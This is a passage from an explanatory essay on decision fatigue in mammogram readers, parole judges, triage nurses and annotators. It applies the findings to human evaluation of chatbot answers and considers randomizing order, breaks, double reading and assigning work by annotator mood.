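None of the differences was significant. The remedy apparently had no decline in detection to correct, because individual readers were as likely to find a cancer in the fortieth woman as in the first. Their recall rate did fall, however, from 6.4% at the start of a batch to 4.6% by the fortieth woman.

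A batch of 40 takes only 20 to 30 minutes, so the trial couldn't rule out fatigue in longer sessions. But many readers went straight on to another batch, and Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, used the trial's records to follow readers through as many as 200 women without a break of 20 minutes or more. The recall rate fell from 4.66% to 3.24% over that stretch, and the average time per woman fell from 74 to 55 seconds. The share of cancers found did not change significantly, even when the researchers included cancers that came to light in the next three years. The recall rate fell similarly for readers who read the cases in reverse order, so a run of easier cases at the end can't explain the drop.

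Taylor-Phillips and colleagues are a little too confident about long sessions when they conclude that accuracy improves with time and that readers should be free to assess 200 women in a row. Their best estimate is that the odds of finding a cancer fell by 0.2% for every five women, or about 4% by the hundredth woman and 8% by the two-hundredth. The margin of error for the full 200 runs from a 21% fall to a 3% rise. They contrast their result with a Norwegian study of 610,104 women, but that study's estimate, a 5% fall over the first hundred, is close to theirs.

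The clearest change was in the readers' standard for recalling women. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues think readers start by recalling women with the faintest signs of cancer and later want more evidence. Not recalling the faintest cases mostly spares healthy women unnecessary tests. A break partly reversed the change. The recall rate started at about 5% after readers had been away for at least eight hours, and at 4.7% when the analysis also counted breaks as short as 20 minutes.

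Three-dimensional mammograms may be more taxing to read, since they contain hundreds of views instead of four. *Radiologist Fatigue, Experience Affect Breast Imaging Call Backs*, from the radiologists' society RSNA, describes research on these mammograms that suggests the effect of fatigue may depend on the radiologist's experience.

### Hungry judges and tired nurses

The most famous evidence that fatigue affects judgment comes from Israeli parole boards. In *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (2011), Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso analyzed 1,112 rulings and found that the boards granted about 65% of requests at the start of a session and almost none at the end. After a food break, the rate returned to about 65%. They cautiously suggested mental exhaustion as the cause, since leaving a prisoner where they are is the easiest decision.

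Critics doubted that the cases came in a random order. Weinshall-Margel and Shapard interviewed people involved in the process and concluded that prisoners without a lawyer, who are less likely to get parole, usually went last in each session. Danziger and colleagues replied that the decline remained when they took lawyers into account, but they didn't report whether it became smaller.

Glöckner (2016), in *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited*, used simulations to show that a judge who never tires could produce much the same curve by avoiding long cases just before a break. Granting parole took 7.4 minutes on average, while refusing it took 5.2. With five minutes left, only 12% of the cases that would end in parole are short enough to finish, compared with 46% of those that would end in refusal. The boards granted 36% of requests overall, but they would grant only about 13% of those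 short enough to finish.

This explanation requires the judge to guess which cases will take long, perhaps from the thickness of the file, but Danziger and colleagues say the boards didn't know the details of the next case. When Glöckner simulated judges who couldn't guess, the decline was much smaller, and it appeared only because the simulations dropped the last 5% of cases in each session, as the original analysis had. Fatigue may still have played some part, but the original curve probably exaggerates its effect greatly. Preference data could be distorted in a similar way if evaluators near the end of a shift skip the longest answers, because the late judgments would then be mostly about short ones.

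A stronger test came from a Swedish telephone service where nurses rate how urgently callers need care. Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues (2025), in *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare*, had a journal accept their plan before they obtained the data, so they couldn't choose the analysis to suit the result. From 231,076 calls to 174 nurses, they picked out two comparisons:

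- **Overlapping shifts:** In the afternoon, nurses who had already worked for 6.5 hours on average took calls alongside others who had worked for about half an hour. Callers reached them in a nearly random order.
- **Breaks:** The researchers compared at least five calls in quick succession before a break with at least five after it.

The researchers predicted that tired nurses would give higher urgency ratings, to be safe, and would more often choose their usual rating for that type of complaint. In every main test, the data were more than 22 times as likely under no fatigue effect as under the predicted effect. An earlier set of calls had shown a time-of-day pattern that looked like fatigue, but this may have been because different kinds of patients call at different hours.

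This is good evidence against a large shift toward caution or habit. It is weaker evidence that the nurses judged equally well when tired, because Andersson and colleagues didn't check whether the ratings were right. If tired nurses had made more random errors, they would have chosen their usual rating less often. Andersson and colleagues tested only for an increase, so they would have counted a decrease as evidence against fatigue.

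Other researchers still see decision fatigue as a real problem. *An integrative review on unveiling the causes and effects of decision fatigue* covers 23 articles. In one of them, which used 605,835 earnings forecasts, financial analysts were less accurate when they issued many forecasts in a day. Accuracy is a better measure of fatigue than a change in ratings, but analysts may also leave the companies they know least until last, which could make their later forecasts less accurate even without fatigue.

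### Breaks, limits and sharing the work

These results don't support a universal limit on session length. People coped well with 30 survey choices, and specialists with far more mammograms, but the tasks differ too much to tell us how many chatbot answers someone can compare in one session. The screening readers also chose their own pace and breaks, which may have helped them. A team could let its evaluators do the same and repeat some items without telling them, to check whether their later judgments are worse.

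The first few answers need as much care as the last. In plain interactive evolution, all later generations descend from the first, so a habit of clicking the left option does the most harm early on, before the evaluator has settled in. A few practice pairs that don't count would take little time and remove much of this risk.

Random order matters even when evaluators don't tire. Suppose they mark harmful chatbot answers and become less strict over 200 answers, just as the screening readers did over 200 women. If they always judge the old version of the chatbot in the first half of a session and the new version in the second, the new version will seem to give roughly 14% fewer harmful answers even if it is no safer. Mixing the two versions' answers throughout the session prevents this.

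Sharing the work between evaluators has benefits that don't depend on fatigue. According to *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*, a single reading of 99,013 mammograms found 616 cancers. A second reader who didn't know the first reader's decisions found 82 more, an increase of 13%, but also raised the number of recalls by 21%. Changing the reading order had no benefit in the English trial, so adding a second evaluator seems to help more than reordering the work.

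If one person judges the early rounds of a campaign and another judges the late ones, a difference in taste between them will look like preference drift, so it is better for everyone to judge part of every round. But if too many people split the work, a much larger share of the answers comes from beginners. If twenty people divide 600 choices equally, for example, each makes only 30.

These findings are hard to apply to an optimization loop, mainly because the items in these studies were fixed in advance. A nurse's rating doesn't affect who calls next, and a missed cancer doesn't make the next mammogram harder to read. In a loop, earlier choices shape later candidates, so a team can randomize the order only within a generation. The candidates also grow more alike, which may bore evaluators, as the repeated options in Bradley and Daly's survey perhaps did.

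A trial of breaks in a loop would therefore have to randomly assign whole runs to include breaks or not, and ask fresh evaluators to compare the final results. The English trial could randomize 37,688 separate batches, but in a loop all of one person's 600 choices would count as a single result, so even a small trial would need dozens of people.

### Assigning work by mood and fatigue

A program could choose the evaluator who is in the best state for each item instead of giving everyone the same schedule. *Improving Annotator Selection in Active Learning*, a master's thesis (Mortágua, 2025), tested this idea for active learning, in which a model selects the examples that are most useful for people to label. A recommender system then ranked the available evaluators based on the example and on their past accuracy, mood and fatigue.

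Mortágua simulated the evaluators. Their moods varied during the day depending on whether they were morning or evening types, and fatigue lowered their performance by 2% in one set of tests and 4% in another. The tasks came from five data sets, including wine quality, handwritten digits and survival on the *Titanic*. Taking mood and fatigue into account reduced labeling errors and the model's uncertainty, and improved the model's accuracy by a smaller amount.

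The result shows that the recommender can use mood and fatigue if they affect people as the simulation assumes, but a real team would first have to measure them. Hours worked may be a poor measure, since the nurses in Andersson and colleagues' study rated calls much the same after six hours as after half an hour. Asking people how they feel may not work either. One of the evaluators who labeled uses of "rather than" found the phrase more and more irritating but didn't label it more harshly.

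The method is also riskier for preferences than for digits, because a handwritten digit has one correct label, while two people can sincerely prefer different chatbot answers. If the program gives morning types most of the early comparisons and evening types most of the late ones, the reward could shift from one group's taste to the other's during the day. Assigning some comparisons at random would reveal such a shift and show whether the program's choices were better than chance.
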